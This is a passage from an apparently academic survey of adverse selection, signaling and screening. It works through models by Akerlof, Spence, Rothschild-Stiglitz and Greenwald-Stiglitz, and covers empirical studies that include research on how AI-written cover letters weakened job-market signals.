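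In other markets, insurers refuse some people at any price. Between 2007 and 2009, the four largest American health insurers rejected about one in seven applications for individual policies. High risk alone does not explain this, since an insurer could charge a high premium. In *Private Information and Insurance Rejections* (2013), Nathaniel Hendren argued that the people insurers reject know too much about their own risk. Rejected applicants have no insurance claims to study, so he used a survey that asked older Americans to estimate their chances of entering a nursing home, becoming unable to work or dying.

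Hendren compared people whom insurers' guidelines would exclude with people whom they would accept. People's own estimates of their risk added a lot to what an insurer could predict from health records in the first group, but little in the second. This makes sense if people who have been ill know more about their prospects than their records show. Two healthy people of the same age look alike to an insurer, and probably neither knows of any difference, but two people who have had a stroke may have very different prospects and a fair idea of them. It also means that researchers who run a correlation test among policyholders are looking for private information in the group where insurers have already found that there is little.

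In *Opportunity Unraveled* (2024), Hendren and Daniel Herbst applied the method to a product that hardly exists: a contract that lets American students finance college by selling a share of their future earnings instead of borrowing. Such a contract would protect students whose careers go badly, but would appeal most to those who expect low earnings. Herbst and Hendren compared students' survey predictions about their own careers with what happened. Students knew a good deal about their future earnings that an investor could not infer from their grades, field of study or family background. To cover the cost of adverse selection, an investor would have to collect about $1.64 in present value for every dollar advanced to a typical student. Herbst and Hendren estimate that students would reject those terms, even though they dislike risk, and that the market therefore unravels. Their argument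 depends on how much students value insurance against low earnings, which is harder to measure than what students know. Investors might also stay away because students who owe a share of their earnings would work less, but Herbst and Hendren judge this a less likely explanation.

### A market that trades at low quality

Hidden quality can also leave a market open but full of poor goods. Tessa Bold and colleagues, in *Lemon Technologies and Adoption* (2017), bought fertilizer and hybrid maize seed in Ugandan shops and tested them. The fertilizer contained on average 30% less nitrogen than it should have, and they estimated that less than half of the seed sold as hybrid was authentic. In field trials, authentic seed and fertilizer gave high average returns but the shop products gave low ones, so farmers who bought little of them were acting sensibly.

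Fertilizer is hard to judge even after use, unlike a typical experience good. Rain, soil and pests also affect the harvest, and a farmer who uses a small amount once a year learns slowly from the results. Sellers therefore gain little from stocking a better product. In Uganda, the main loss is that too little good fertilizer and seed reaches farmers. This is closer to Akerlof's point that hidden quality weakens the reward for creating quality than to his example of owners withdrawing good cars from the market.

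The finding does not hold everywhere. In *Misperceived Quality* (2021), Hope Michelson and colleagues reported that nearly all the fertilizer they tested from shops in Tanzania met the nitrogen standard, but that farmers there believed much of it was adulterated. If buyers cannot check quality, a false belief that goods are bad can reduce demand almost as much as a true one, and good sellers have no simple way to correct it.

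### Measuring the loss

A study can find selection without measuring how much it costs. Liran Einav, Amy Finkelstein and Mark Cullen proposed a way to measure that cost in *Estimating Welfare in Insurance Markets Using Variation in Prices* (2010). They studied employees of the aluminum company Alcoa, who could choose between a basic health plan and a more generous one. The extra price of the generous plan differed between parts of the company, for reasons that seemed unrelated to the employees' health.

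Such price differences are useful because they show two things at once. The share of employees who buy at each price gives the demand curve. The average claims of those who buy at each price give the average cost curve. Under adverse selection, average cost falls as more people buy, since the people who join when the price drops are cheaper to cover than those who were already in. The two curves together also give the cost of the marginal buyer, the person who buys only because the price fell slightly. If Q is the share who buy and AC(Q) their average cost, then

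MC(Q) = d[Q × AC(Q)]/dQ.

Competing insurers have to cover their average cost (AC), so the market settles where demand meets AC. The efficient outcome is where demand meets marginal cost (MC), because everyone who values the extra cover at more than it costs to provide then has it. Under adverse selection, MC lies below AC, so too few people buy.

At Alcoa, the fitted curves put the competitive price at about $463 a year, with 62% of employees buying. The efficient price was about $264, at which 76% would buy. The last person to buy in the competitive market valued the extra cover at $463 but cost about $136 less than that to insure. This gap shrinks to zero at the efficient point, so the loss is a triangle:

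½ × (0.76 − 0.62) × $136 ≈ $9.50 per employee per year.

The loss to society was about 3% of the total gain that efficient pricing would have produced. Although the price was far from efficient, the loss was small because the people it kept out valued the extra cover only slightly more than it cost to provide. Einav and colleagues also estimated that raising taxes to subsidize the efficient price would have cost more than the subsidy gained.

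### Why most of these markets survive

One reason is that many people have a pressing motive to trade that is unrelated to quality. In the Danish model, households that lose income sell good cars despite the penalty. When Blundell and colleagues cut the variance of lasting income shocks in the model to a quarter of its original value, fewer than 1% of owners sold within a year and the penalty rose above 20%. When they made it impossible to borrow against a car, the penalty fell from 12% to 9%, because more owners of good cars had to sell when money was short. A taste for new cars has a similar effect. Igal Hendel and Alessandro Lizzeri's *Adverse Selection in Durable Goods Markets* (1999) adds a market for new goods to Akerlof's model and finds that the used market never shuts down.

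Markets also survive where the better-informed side knows little that the other side does not. This fits the findings on Lacko's newer cars, new drivers in France and Israel, and the healthy applicants whom insurers accept. In long-term care insurance, people do know something about their own risk, but low-risk people also buy coverage because they are cautious, which offsets the effect of that knowledge.

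Rules keep other markets working. French drivers must buy liability cover even if the premium is high, and many of the annuity buyers that Finkelstein and Poterba studied had to turn their pension savings into an annuity. Such mandates keep low-risk customers in the market, though customers may still choose contracts according to their risk, as the annuity buyers did. Inspection reduces the information gap between buyers and sellers. At the auction that Genesove studied, an arbitrator could cancel a sale over an undeclared gross defect such as failed brakes, but not over a bad transmission.

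These explanations come mostly from markets that exist, and a market that never opened leaves no sales data. The studies that found little selection may therefore have covered markets where there was little to find, and their average result is a poor guide to the total damage from hidden quality. Surveys of what people know about themselves, as in Hendren's work, can get around this, but only if someone asked the right question years before the outcome. The Alcoa estimate has the same limit, as Einav and colleagues acknowledge. It measures the loss from mispricing two plans that the company already offered, and would miss any loss that arose because no insurer sold a better plan that would have attracted high-cost customers.

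## Signaling by the side that knows

The owner of a good car withdraws it from sale because buyers will not pay what it is worth. He would do better to convince them of its quality, but telling them the car is good does not work because the owner of a bad car can say the same. He has to do something that the owner of a bad car would not find worth copying. Economists call this signaling. The informed side reveals its type through an observable action that takes money or effort. Spence (1973) worked out the idea in *Job Market Signaling* for workers who know how productive they are and employers who do not.

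### Schooling that teaches nothing

In Spence's example, less able workers produce 1 and more able workers produce 2. Employers cannot tell them apart when hiring and pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce. If q is the share of less able workers, without further information everyone earns the average, 2 − q.

Workers can get schooling before they apply, although it adds nothing to what they produce. A unit of schooling costs a less able worker 1 and an able worker 0.5, counting time and effort as well as money. Spence measured schooling by an index of level and achievement, but a unit is easiest to think of as a year.

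Suppose employers believe that people with at least y* years of schooling are able and that everyone else is not. They pay 2 to those who meet the standard and 1 to the rest. Nobody buys more than y* years or stops partway, because the extra schooling would bring no extra pay. Each worker therefore compares two options:

- A less able worker nets 1 without schooling and 2 − y* with it, and so stays out of school if y* is above 1.
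- An able worker nets 1 without schooling and 2 − y*/2 with it, and so goes to school if y* is below 2.

Any standard between 1 and 2 years separates the workers and confirms employers' beliefs. This is a separating equilibrium, in which people's actions reveal their types. Spence described a loop in which employers hire, see what workers produce, revise their beliefs and set new wages. The loop settles when what employers see no longer contradicts their beliefs. Workers simply respond to the wages on offer and need not think of themselves as signaling.

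The lowest standard that works is just above one year, which leaves an able worker with just under 1.5. Whether that makes the able worker better off depends on how many less able workers there are.

| Share of less able workers | Everyone's wage without signaling | Able worker's net income with signaling | Less able worker's income with signaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.5 | 1 |
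| 75% | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1 |

If the less able are under half the workforce, even able workers would be better off without signaling. But an able worker who skips schooling alone does worse, because employers take him for a less able one and pay him 1. If the less able are the majority, able workers gain from signaling, but only at the expense of the others. Output is the same with or without signaling, so the workforce as a whole loses what it spends on schooling. With equal numbers of each type, average net income falls from 1.5 to 1.25. Requiring more schooling wastes more without sorting workers any better. If employers require 1.8 years, an able worker nets only 1.1.

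This arithmetic depends on able workers accepting the average wage. If they have better options, they may leave the market, as owners of good cars do, and signaling can then bring them back. Suppose three quarters of workers are less able and able workers could earn 1.4 on their own. The average wage of 1.25 is too low to keep the able workers, so they leave and the wage falls to 1. With signaling, able workers net almost 1.5 and take the jobs, while the less able still earn 1. Spence acknowledged that putting the right people in the right jobs has social value, and thought signaling should be compared with other realistic ways of sorting them.

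### What makes a signal work

Schooling separates the workers because the able would accept another year of it for a smaller raise. They would accept a raise of 0.5, while the less able would want a raise of 1, so any raise in between attracts only the able. Economists call this condition single crossing because, on a graph of schooling against wages, the curve joining all the combinations that an able worker likes equally well crosses the matching curve for a less able worker only once.

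The size of the cost difference determines how wasteful the signal is. If a year costs a less able worker a₁ and an able worker a₂, the standards that separate them are those for which

1/a₁ < y* < 1/a₂.

At the lowest standard that separates the two types, an able worker spends a₂/a₁ on schooling and gains from signaling if q is greater than a₂/a₁. If the signal costs able workers a tenth of what it costs the others, each able worker spends only 0.1 on it. If both types face the same cost, no standard separates them.

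A cost difference is necessary for signaling but not sufficient. Spence's counterexample is a school system that offers only one year or three. One year is not enough to keep the less able out, and three years cost an able worker 1.5, which is more than the raise. Schooling also fails as a signal if it raises output so much that everyone gets it, because employers then learn nothing from seeing it.

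### Too many equilibria

Spence's model has an equilibrium for every schooling standard between 1 and 2 years. It also has pooling equilibria, in which everyone behaves alike. If employers expect schooling to be unrelated to ability, they pay everyone the average, nobody goes to school, and employers see nothing to change their minds. Everyone may also get the same useless qualification. Suppose half the workers are less able, and employers pay 1.5 to people with 0.4 years of schooling and 1 to people with less. Even a less able worker nets 1.1 with the schooling and only 1 without it, so everyone meets the requirement and employers learn nothing about ability from it.

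Groups with the same abilities can also end up in different equilibria. If employers judge men and women separately, the standard might settle at 1.1 years for men and 1.9 for women. An able man would then net 1.45 and an able woman 1.05. In the model, this gap comes entirely from what employers have learned to expect, though an observer might blame something outside the job market.

Theorists have looked for reasons to expect one equilibrium over the others. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, John Riley showed in 1975 that only the separating equilibrium with the lowest standard survives if employers experiment with wages. In-Koo Cho and David Kreps reached the same equilibrium in 1987 by asking what an employer should conclude from a choice that nobody was expected to make. Under their intuitive criterion, the employer should rule out any type of worker who could not gain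 from the choice, no matter what the employer concluded from it. An equilibrium fails if an able worker would gain from the choice once the employer has ruled out the less able.

Suppose the standard is 1.6 years of schooling, so that able workers net 1.2, and an applicant has only 1.1 years. A less able worker with 1.1 years would net at most 0.9, which is less than the 1 available without schooling. The employer should therefore conclude that the applicant is able and pay 2. The applicant then nets 1.45, so able workers will abandon the 1.6-year standard. The same reasoning eliminates every separating standard except the lowest.

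The criterion also eliminates pooling, even when everyone prefers it. If a quarter of workers are less able and nobody goes to school, everyone earns 1.75. An applicant who got 0.4 years of schooling and was taken to be able would net 1.8 if able, but at most 1.6 if less able. Only an able worker could gain from this, so the criterion rejects pooling in favor of an equilibrium in which able workers net 1.5 and the others 1. But the argument is weaker once all able workers get 0.4 years. Employers would then pay only 1 to people without schooling, so the less able would want 0.4 years too, and schooling at that level would no longer show who is able. The criterion is more convincing as an account of how an employer might interpret one unexpected applicant than as a forecast of a whole market's equilibrium.

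### Costly signals and cheap talk

Economists call messages that cost nothing to send "cheap talk". In Spence's market, cheap talk is useless because every applicant wants the higher wage and would claim high ability. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can carry some information when the sender and receiver want similar things.

In a standard example of their model, an adviser knows a number, such as the right budget for a project, that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants to choose that number, but the adviser wants the choice to be 0.1 higher. The listener cannot trust an exact figure, because the adviser would exaggerate it. A vague statement can still be credible. If the adviser says only "low" for numbers below 0.3 and "high" for the rest, the listener will choose 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. When the true number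 is 0.3, the adviser would like 0.4, which is equally far from both choices. The adviser therefore prefers "low" below 0.3 and "high" above it, and has no reason to lie. No finer report is credible with a bias of 0.1, and if the bias is 0.25 or more, the listener learns nothing from the adviser.

### Whether diplomas signal

Schooling teaches skills, so the higher pay of graduates does not show that schooling is a signal. To isolate signaling, researchers compare people with the same skills, only some of whom hold a credential. In *Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED*, Tyler, Murnane and Willett (2000) studied a test that American high-school dropouts can pass to earn a certificate equivalent to a diploma. States set different pass marks, so a score that earned the certificate in one state could fall short in another. The certificate raised the earnings of young white dropouts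 by 10 to 19%, but had no statistically significant effect for minority dropouts.

Clark and Martorell (2014), in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, compared workers who barely passed the exams that some states require for a diploma with workers who barely failed, since the two groups should be almost equally skilled. If employers knew only whether someone had a diploma, they would pay a person who barely passed as much as the average graduate, and earnings would jump at the pass mark. In a working-paper version based on records from Florida and Texas, Martorell and Clark (2010) estimated that the diploma had little effect on earnings, and could rule out a signaling value above 5 or 6%.

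Both results may be right. A dropout has little else to show an employer, while someone who narrowly misses a diploma may have years of attendance, grades and references. But this would not explain why the certificate made no detectable difference for minority dropouts. Neither study tests whether years of schooling are a signal, because each compares people who differ only in whether they received the credential.

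### When a signal becomes cheap

Writing an application letter for a particular job used to take more time than copying an old one, so a tailored letter had some value as a signal. Language models removed most of that extra time. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what followed on Freelancer.com, a platform where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a written proposal. Their data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024.

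A language model graded each proposal on nine questions, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job post and understood the task. Questions about tailoring counted double, and a proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker scored zero on them. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Workers spent an average of only a minute and a half on an application, but those who took longer wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

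By the spring of 2024, the value of a better score had fallen to about $15. Proposals written with the platform's own AI tool scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals written before ChatGPT, and those that took workers longer now scored lower. Scores varied more than before, so proposals had not all become alike, but a high score no longer predicted that a worker would finish the job well. The time a worker spent on the proposal still predicted this, but employers cannot see it.

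Galdin and Silbert estimated how this affects who gets the work by fitting a model to data from before ChatGPT, then simulating the same market without written signals. In their model, as in Spence's, able workers need less effort to produce a good signal. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs and therefore needed higher pay, so they lost out when employers could no longer recognize them and relied more on price, just as the owner of a good car loses out when buyers can't tell it from a bad one.

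In the simulation, the combined gains of workers and employers fell by only 1%. Wages fell by 5% and workers' overall gains from the market by 4%, even though workers no longer spent time on proposals. Employers gained slightly because lower pay more than made up for lower ability. The simulation describes an extreme case in which proposals are worthless, whereas actual employers in 2024 still valued tailoring more than half as much as they had before.

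Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how employers on the same platform responded after it introduced its AI tool in April 2023. Only workers with certain paid memberships could use the tool, and employers could not see who had used it. Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by the overlap in keywords between a cover letter and the job post. Access to the tool increased tailoring, most of all for workers whose letters had been generic. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (an employer contacting the applicant) weakened by 52%, and by 36% even for letters written without the tool. As in Akerlof's market, workers who still made the effort themselves lost part of their reward because employers could not tell them from the rest.

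Employers turned to workers' track records instead. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score became 22% stronger. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that employers filled or workers completed. This is compatible with the simulation, where the number of hires also barely changed and the main effect was on who was hired. Reputation is an imperfect replacement for proposals. Galdin and Silbert estimated that reputation and the other visible characteristics in their model explained only about 3% of the variation in the ability that proposals had revealed. Relying on reputation also favors established workers over newcomers, who have no track record.

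Applicants for a first full-time job have the same difficulty. *Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments on cover letters for such jobs. In the first, 137 students at two Dutch universities wrote to one of four large companies, and a randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT. Recruiters who did not know about the experiment rated the ChatGPT group's letters about 0.2 standard deviations higher, with the largest gains among the weakest letters. But the group's chances of an interview did not detectably improve. ChatGPT mostly helped with openings and closings, while recruiters cared more about clarity and the applicant's motivation. The students used GPT-3.5 in the spring of 2024, and the much stronger models of 2026 may write more convincingly about motivation.

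In the second experiment, 401 recruiters judged a selection of these letters and could not tell better than chance which writers had used ChatGPT. When told who had used it, they rated the best unaided letters more highly and were more likely to invite their writers to an interview. A good letter can therefore keep some of its value as a signal if employers know how the applicant wrote it, but they can't rely on the applicant's word alone, because anyone can claim to have written unaided. Using a model based on both experiments, Abbas Nejad and colleagues estimate that less informative letters reduce efficiency by up to 0.8%.

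## Screening by the side that does not know

An employer who cannot trust what applicants say about themselves may still learn from which job they choose. If the jobs differ in the right way, able and less able workers will apply for different ones. Economists call it screening when the uninformed side offers options that lead different types of people to choose differently. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, worked out the theory for insurers who cannot tell high-risk customers from low-risk ones.

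In Akerlof's market, a car had one price, which people could accept or refuse. An insurance contract sets both a premium and an amount of cover, so an insurer can sell a little cover at a low rate without selling a lot at that rate. This lets customers sort themselves, but it can also leave the market with no equilibrium.

### Two kinds of customer

Suppose that every customer has $100 and may lose $75 of it. High risks suffer the loss with probability 0.5 and low risks with probability 0.2. Customers know their own risk, and insurers know only how many of each kind there are. A contract consists of a premium m, which the customer pays in any case, and cover q, which the insurer pays out after a loss. A customer with loss probability p values it at

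(1 − p)√(100 − m) + p√(25 + q − m).

The square root means an extra dollar matters more to someone who has less, so these customers dislike risk. Squaring the result gives the guaranteed sum the customer would like equally well. Going without insurance is worth a guaranteed $56.25 to a high-risk customer and $81 to a low-risk one.

If insurers could see each customer's risk, competition would push each premium down to the expected payout. High-risk customers would pay $37.50 for full cover and end up with $62.50 whether or not they had a loss. Low-risk customers would pay $15 and end up with $85.

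Rothschild and Stiglitz model a market in which insurers can't see customers' risk. They define an equilibrium as a set of contracts in which none loses money and no insurer could add another that would at least break even, assuming all other offers stay the same. They also assume that each customer buys only one contract. Without this assumption, customers could escape any limit on cover by combining several small policies. Rothschild and Stiglitz defend it by pointing out that many policies are void if the customer holds another, or pay only for losses not insured elsewhere.

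### Why a shared contract cannot last

If 10% of customers are high risks, the average probability of a loss is 0.23, and full cover for everyone breaks even at a premium of $17.25. Each customer then ends up with $82.75.

A rival can now offer $65 of cover for $14, which is slightly less cover at a lower rate. This contract is worth about $83.95 to low risks, so they switch. It is worth about $80.90 to high risks, who stay with the original insurer because they are more likely to need the extra $10 of cover. The rival expects to pay out $13 per customer and make a profit of $1 on each. The original insurer keeps only the high risks and loses $20.25 on each.

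A rival can draw low-risk customers away from any contract that both groups buy. High-risk customers will always pay more than low-risk customers for a little extra cover, so the rival can offer slightly less cover and cut the premium by an amount that attracts only the low-risk group. This difference in willingness to pay is the single-crossing condition from Spence's model, with cover in place of schooling.

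### The pair that separates

If an equilibrium exists, the two groups must therefore buy different contracts, and competition makes each contract break even. High-risk buyers get full cover for $37.50, and no rival could offer them anything better without losing money.

Low risks cannot have full cover at their own fair premium of $15, because high risks would buy it too. Even $20 of cover for $4 would be worth about $65.60 to a high risk, more than the $62.50 from full cover at the high-risk rate. The most that insurers can sell at the low-risk rate is the amount that leaves high risks indifferent:

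½√(100 − 0.2q) + ½√(25 + 0.8q) = √62.5, so q ≈ 12.87.

Low-risk buyers therefore pay $2.57 for $12.87 of cover against a $75 loss. This leaves them as well off as if they had $82.53 for certain, which is about $1.50 better than having no insurance. Full insurance at a fair price would have left them $4 better off.

High risks gain nothing from the cover that low risks give up. They end up with $62.50, the same as if low risks did not exist. If high risks admitted that they were high risks, low risks could have full cover and nobody would be worse off, but an individual high risk has no reason to admit it.

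### When no equilibrium exists

The separating pair fails when there are few high risks, because low risks then lose more by giving up cover than by sharing a contract with high risks. Full cover for everyone leaves each customer with 85 − 22.5λ dollars, where λ is the share of high risks. Low risks prefer this to their $82.53 under the separating pair if λ is below about 11%, and high risks always prefer it to their $62.50. With 10% high risks, an insurer could charge $17.40, attract the whole market and make 15 cents per customer. But no shared contract can last either, so there is no equilibrium.

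Low risks prefer a shared contract with less than full cover, because they pay more than their own fair rate for each dollar of it. Such a contract therefore competes better against the pair than full cover does, and it raises the threshold share of high risks to about 15%. An insurer that sells two contracts, and uses profits on low risks to subsidize high risks, can upset the pair whenever high risks make up less than about 21% of buyers.

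Rothschild and Stiglitz found no simple intuitive explanation for why an equilibrium can fail to exist, but they identified two conditions that make this likely. Either low-risk customers lose little by sharing a contract with high-risk customers, because the latter are few or not much riskier, or they lose a lot by separating, because they strongly dislike risk. With a continuous range of risks, some customers are always similar enough to share a contract, and Riley (1979), in *Informational Equilibrium*, showed that no equilibrium of this kind then exists. In a later survey, *Silver Signals*, Riley (2001) added that this depends on everyone taking part, and that an equilibrium can exist if the lowest types have a better option outside the market.

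The problem also arises only when insurers make definite offers. If they may randomize, so that rivals cannot predict their contracts, the game does have equilibria. It is less clear how a market without a stable set of contracts would behave. Riley describes a model by Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson in which employers base each period's wages on what they saw in the previous period, and a labor market of this type alternates between two states. He considers such employers too naive, because they would presumably come to expect the cycle.

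### Repairs

Picard (2009) observes that most of the repairs let insurers react to one another. Charles Wilson assumed that an insurer considering a new contract expects others to withdraw any contract that the new one makes unprofitable. In the earlier example, a rival sold $65 of cover for $14. Once the full-cover contract is withdrawn, high risks buy the rival's contract too, which raises its average cost to $14.95, so the rival loses money. A rival who foresees this will not offer the contract.

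Wilson's anticipatory equilibrium always exists in the two-type model. It is the separating pair of contracts when that pair is stable, and otherwise the shared contract that low-risk customers like best. When 10% of customers are high-risk, everyone gets about $48 of cover for $11. Rothschild and Stiglitz called the idea "a peculiar halfway house" because insurers respond to a newcomer by dropping policies but never by adding any. They also doubted that a single firm in a competitive market would consider how other firms might respond.

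In Hajime Miyazaki's model, each insurer offers a menu of contracts and can offset losses on one with profits on another. In the example, high risks get full cover for about $26, below its cost of $37.50, and each low risk pays about $1.25 more than their cover costs. The subsidy makes high risks less eager to pose as low risks, so insurers can sell low risks $44 of cover instead of $13 without attracting high risks. Mimra and Wambach (2011), in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation for the Wilson Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, derived these menus from a game in which insurers see each other's offers and may then withdraw their own. But the game also has equilibria in which insurers jointly make a profit. Gemmo, Kubitza and Rothschild (2018), in *The Existence of the Miyazaki-Wilson-Spence Equilibrium with Continuous Type Distributions*, proved that Miyazaki's kind of equilibrium still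 exists with a continuous range of risks.

Riley assumed the opposite reaction, in which insurers respond to a newcomer by adding contracts. A newcomer who tries to attract the whole market with a shared contract will then lose the low risks to a new contract with less coverage and be left with the high risks. Insurers who foresee this won't offer the shared contract, so the separating pair is the only reactive equilibrium, no matter how few high risks there are. Riley conjectured that if insurers could both add and drop contracts, his outcome and Wilson's would both be equilibria.

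Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko dropped the assumption that insurers know everything their customers buy. In their model, firms and customers choose what to disclose. Everyone buys the shared contract that low-risk customers like best, and high-risk customers secretly top it up to full cover at a rate that reflects their higher risk.

With 10% high risks, the proposals give these results, where "worth" is the certain sum that a customer would like equally well:

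| Outcome | Cover for low risks | Worth to low risks | Cover for high risks | Worth to high risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating pair (Riley) | $12.87 | $82.53 | $75 | $62.50 |
| Shared contract (Wilson) | $48.38 | $83.17 | $48.38 | $74.97 |
| Subsidized menu (Miyazaki) | $44.28 | $83.24 | $75 | $73.73 |
| Shared contract with secret top-up | $48.38 | $83.17 | $75 | $75.56 |

The choice of equilibrium concept makes little difference to low-risk buyers' welfare here, but it almost quadruples their insurance cover and is worth more than $11 to each high-risk buyer.

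Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017), in *Perfect Competition in Markets with Adverse Selection*, returned to the price-taking approach of Akerlof's model. Every possible contract has a price, and the price of each contract that people buy equals the average cost of covering its buyers. This rule does not set prices for contracts that nobody buys. If those prices could be anything, a market with no trade would count as an equilibrium, because every contract could be too expensive. Azevedo and Gottlieb add a few imaginary customers who buy every contract and never make a claim, then let their number shrink to zero. These customers lower the price of an otherwise unsold contract until some real customer is on the point of buying it.

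An equilibrium of this kind always exists, even if customers differ in several hidden ways. In the two-type example it is again the separating pair. Offering full cover to everyone does not upset the pair, because each insurer is small and cannot turn customers away. A modest price cut would attract only high risks, and a price low enough to attract low risks would bring in far more people than a small insurer could serve.

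Azevedo and Gottlieb acknowledge that this result is awkward. Low risks get the full $75 of cover if there are no high risks, but only $12.87 if one customer in a million is a high risk. Azevedo and Gottlieb attribute this partly to the assumption that there are only two types of customer, and do not claim to have settled whether Riley's or Wilson's outcome is more reasonable. Their model is more useful for more complex cases. When they required everyone in a simulated health insurance market to buy at least 60% cover, customers who cost less to insure joined the minimum plan and its price fell, which led some people with more generous plans to reduce their cover.

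### Who moves first

In screening, the uninformed side moves first, whereas in signaling the informed side does. Stiglitz and Weiss (1990), in *Sorting Out the Differences Between Signaling and Screening Models*, explain why the order matters. An employer who makes an unexpected offer can predict the response, because workers compare the pay with the cost of schooling. When a worker gets an unexpected amount of schooling, the response depends on what employers infer from it. If they would infer low ability, the worker does not try it, so pessimistic beliefs can sustain many different equilibria.

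Spence's example had many equilibria. If employers instead move first and offer wages tied to schooling, competition eliminates every standard except the lowest, at which able workers net 1.5. If less able workers are the majority, this is the equilibrium. If they are only a quarter of the workforce, the average worker produces 1.75, so an employer can offer 1.7 to anyone without schooling, attract everyone and still profit. In that case, no equilibrium exists.

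Stiglitz and Weiss show that the screening equilibria are a subset of the signaling equilibria only under fairly strong conditions. When the informed side moves first, as in signaling, competition makes every contract break even, but in some screening equilibria certain contracts earn a profit.

Signaling's advantage may also be smaller than it looks. The intuitive criterion selects the lowest standard by checking which single type could gain from an unexpected choice. Sanford Grossman and Motty Perry proposed checking groups of types as well. Suppose a quarter of workers are less able, and a worker unexpectedly has 0.1 years of schooling. If employers conclude that the worker could be of either type and pay 1.75, both types do better than before, so the conclusion is consistent and the equilibrium fails. According to Riley's survey, no signaling equilibrium passes this test in exactly the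 cases where screening has no equilibrium. Riley saw no good reason to accept the intuitive criterion and reject the stricter one, and concluded that a credible equilibrium will not always exist.

### Menus in practice

In the model, people who buy more cover pay more per dollar of it, the reverse of a bulk discount. In the example, high-risk buyers pay 50 cents per dollar of cover and low-risk buyers pay 20 cents. Car insurers offer a similar choice when they charge less to customers who accept a larger deductible. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a 1994 study of one car insurer, by Robert Puelz and Arthur Snow, that found support for both adverse selection and signaling through the choice of contract. Georges Dionne, Christian Gouriéroux and Charles Vanasse replied in 2001 that the study could have found this because it adjusted too simply for what the insurer already knew about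 its customers.

The British annuity buyers and experienced Israeli drivers discussed earlier also chose contracts that matched their risk, though moral hazard could explain part of the link for the drivers.

In *Screening on Loan Terms* (2018), Andrew Hertzberg, Andres Liberman and Daniel Paravisini separated the effect of who chooses a loan from the effect of its terms. They compared borrowers on an online lending platform who looked alike on paper and took the same three-year loan. Only some of them could have chosen a five-year loan instead. Where the longer loan was available, fewer people took the three-year loan, and those who did defaulted less often. Since both groups held the same contract, its terms cannot explain the difference. The likely reason is that people who doubted their ability to repay preferred the longer loan.

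Riley points out that a monopolist also gains by separating types, so a menu that sorts customers may not come from the kind of competition that Rothschild and Stiglitz described. In his labor-market example, a single employer distorts the contract for less productive workers to keep more of the value that productive workers produce, whereas competing employers distort the contract for productive workers. To tell monopoly from competition, a researcher would need to know which customers receive the distorted contract and how much profit each contract makes.

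## The Greenwald–Stiglitz theorem step by step

Rothschild and Stiglitz's insurance equilibrium, when it exists, gives low-risk customers the best contract that high-risk customers will not want to copy. Greenwald and Stiglitz showed in 1986 that a government with no more information than the insurers can still improve on this equilibrium, although that had seemed impossible because the contract was already the best of its kind. The government can tax or subsidize ordinary goods, and when quality is hidden, some small tax or subsidy almost always makes it possible for everyone to gain.

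The same argument covers adverse selection, signaling, moral hazard and missing insurance markets. In each case, people's choices together change something that each person takes as given.

### The economy and the test

Households buy goods at consumer prices q, and firms sell them at producer prices p. The government sets the tax on each good, t = q − p, where a negative tax is a subsidy. It also pays each household h a lump sum Iʰ, which may be negative. Households own the firms and receive their profits. One good serves as money and carries no tax.

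The model adds a set of variables, z, to the economy of the first welfare theorem. These variables affect households' well-being or firms' profits, and everyone takes them as given, although people's choices jointly determine them. Smoke in the air is a traditional example. The average quality of used cars works the same way, because an owner who puts a good car up for sale raises the average too little to take into account. Other examples are the average care that insured people take and the time customers spend waiting in line.

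Two functions describe how well people and firms do:

- Eʰ(q, z, u) is the least that household h must spend to reach utility u.
- πᶠ(p, z) is the largest profit that firm f can earn.

Suppose that the economy starts in equilibrium with no taxes or transfers. The government then introduces a small tax and adjusts the lump sums so that every household keeps its original utility ūʰ:

Iʰ + household h's share of profits = Eʰ(q, z, ūʰ).

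If households buy a total of x, the government's net revenue is

R = t · x − ΣIʰ.

If R rises above zero, the government has money left after compensating everyone that it can use to make people better off. If the tax lowers R, a small subsidy on the same good raises it. The original equilibrium can therefore be constrained Pareto efficient only if dR/dt = 0 for every tax.

### What cancels and what remains

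A tax on a single good is enough to show how the calculation works. A small increase dt in the tax changes the producer price by dp and the consumer price by dq = dp + dt. Purchases, production and incomes then change. Most of these effects disappear from the final result.

The envelope theorem lets us ignore how people change their choices in response to a small price change. Suppose that a household buys 100 liters of milk a year and the price rises by one cent. The household needs about $1 more to stay as well off as before. Buying one liter less saves it only about half a cent, because it had already chosen the amount that suited it best, so the last liter was worth barely more than it cost. If the price rises by only a tenth of a cent, the household needs about 10 cents more, and cutting back saves it a two-hundredth of a cent. For a small enough price rise, the saving is negligible,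 and the cost to the household is the amount it buys times the rise. By the same reasoning, a firm gains the amount it sells times the rise in its price.

If firms sell a total of y, the lump sums that keep every household's utility unchanged must therefore rise by

ΣdIʰ = x dq − y dp − (Π − B) dt,

where

Π = Σ (∂πᶠ/∂z)(dz/dt) and B = Σ (∂Eʰ/∂z)(dz/dt).

For each unit of tax, the change in z adds Π to firms' profits and B to what households must spend to stay as well off as before.

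Price changes also cancel between buyers and sellers. Since the market clears, x equals y, and any change in the producer price costs buyers exactly what it earns sellers. An effect of one person's actions on others that works only through prices is called a pecuniary externality. Economists traditionally saw no inefficiency in such effects because the gains and losses add up to zero. In the equation above, x dq − y dp reduces to x dt, which is the tax that households pay. The government collects the same amount, so

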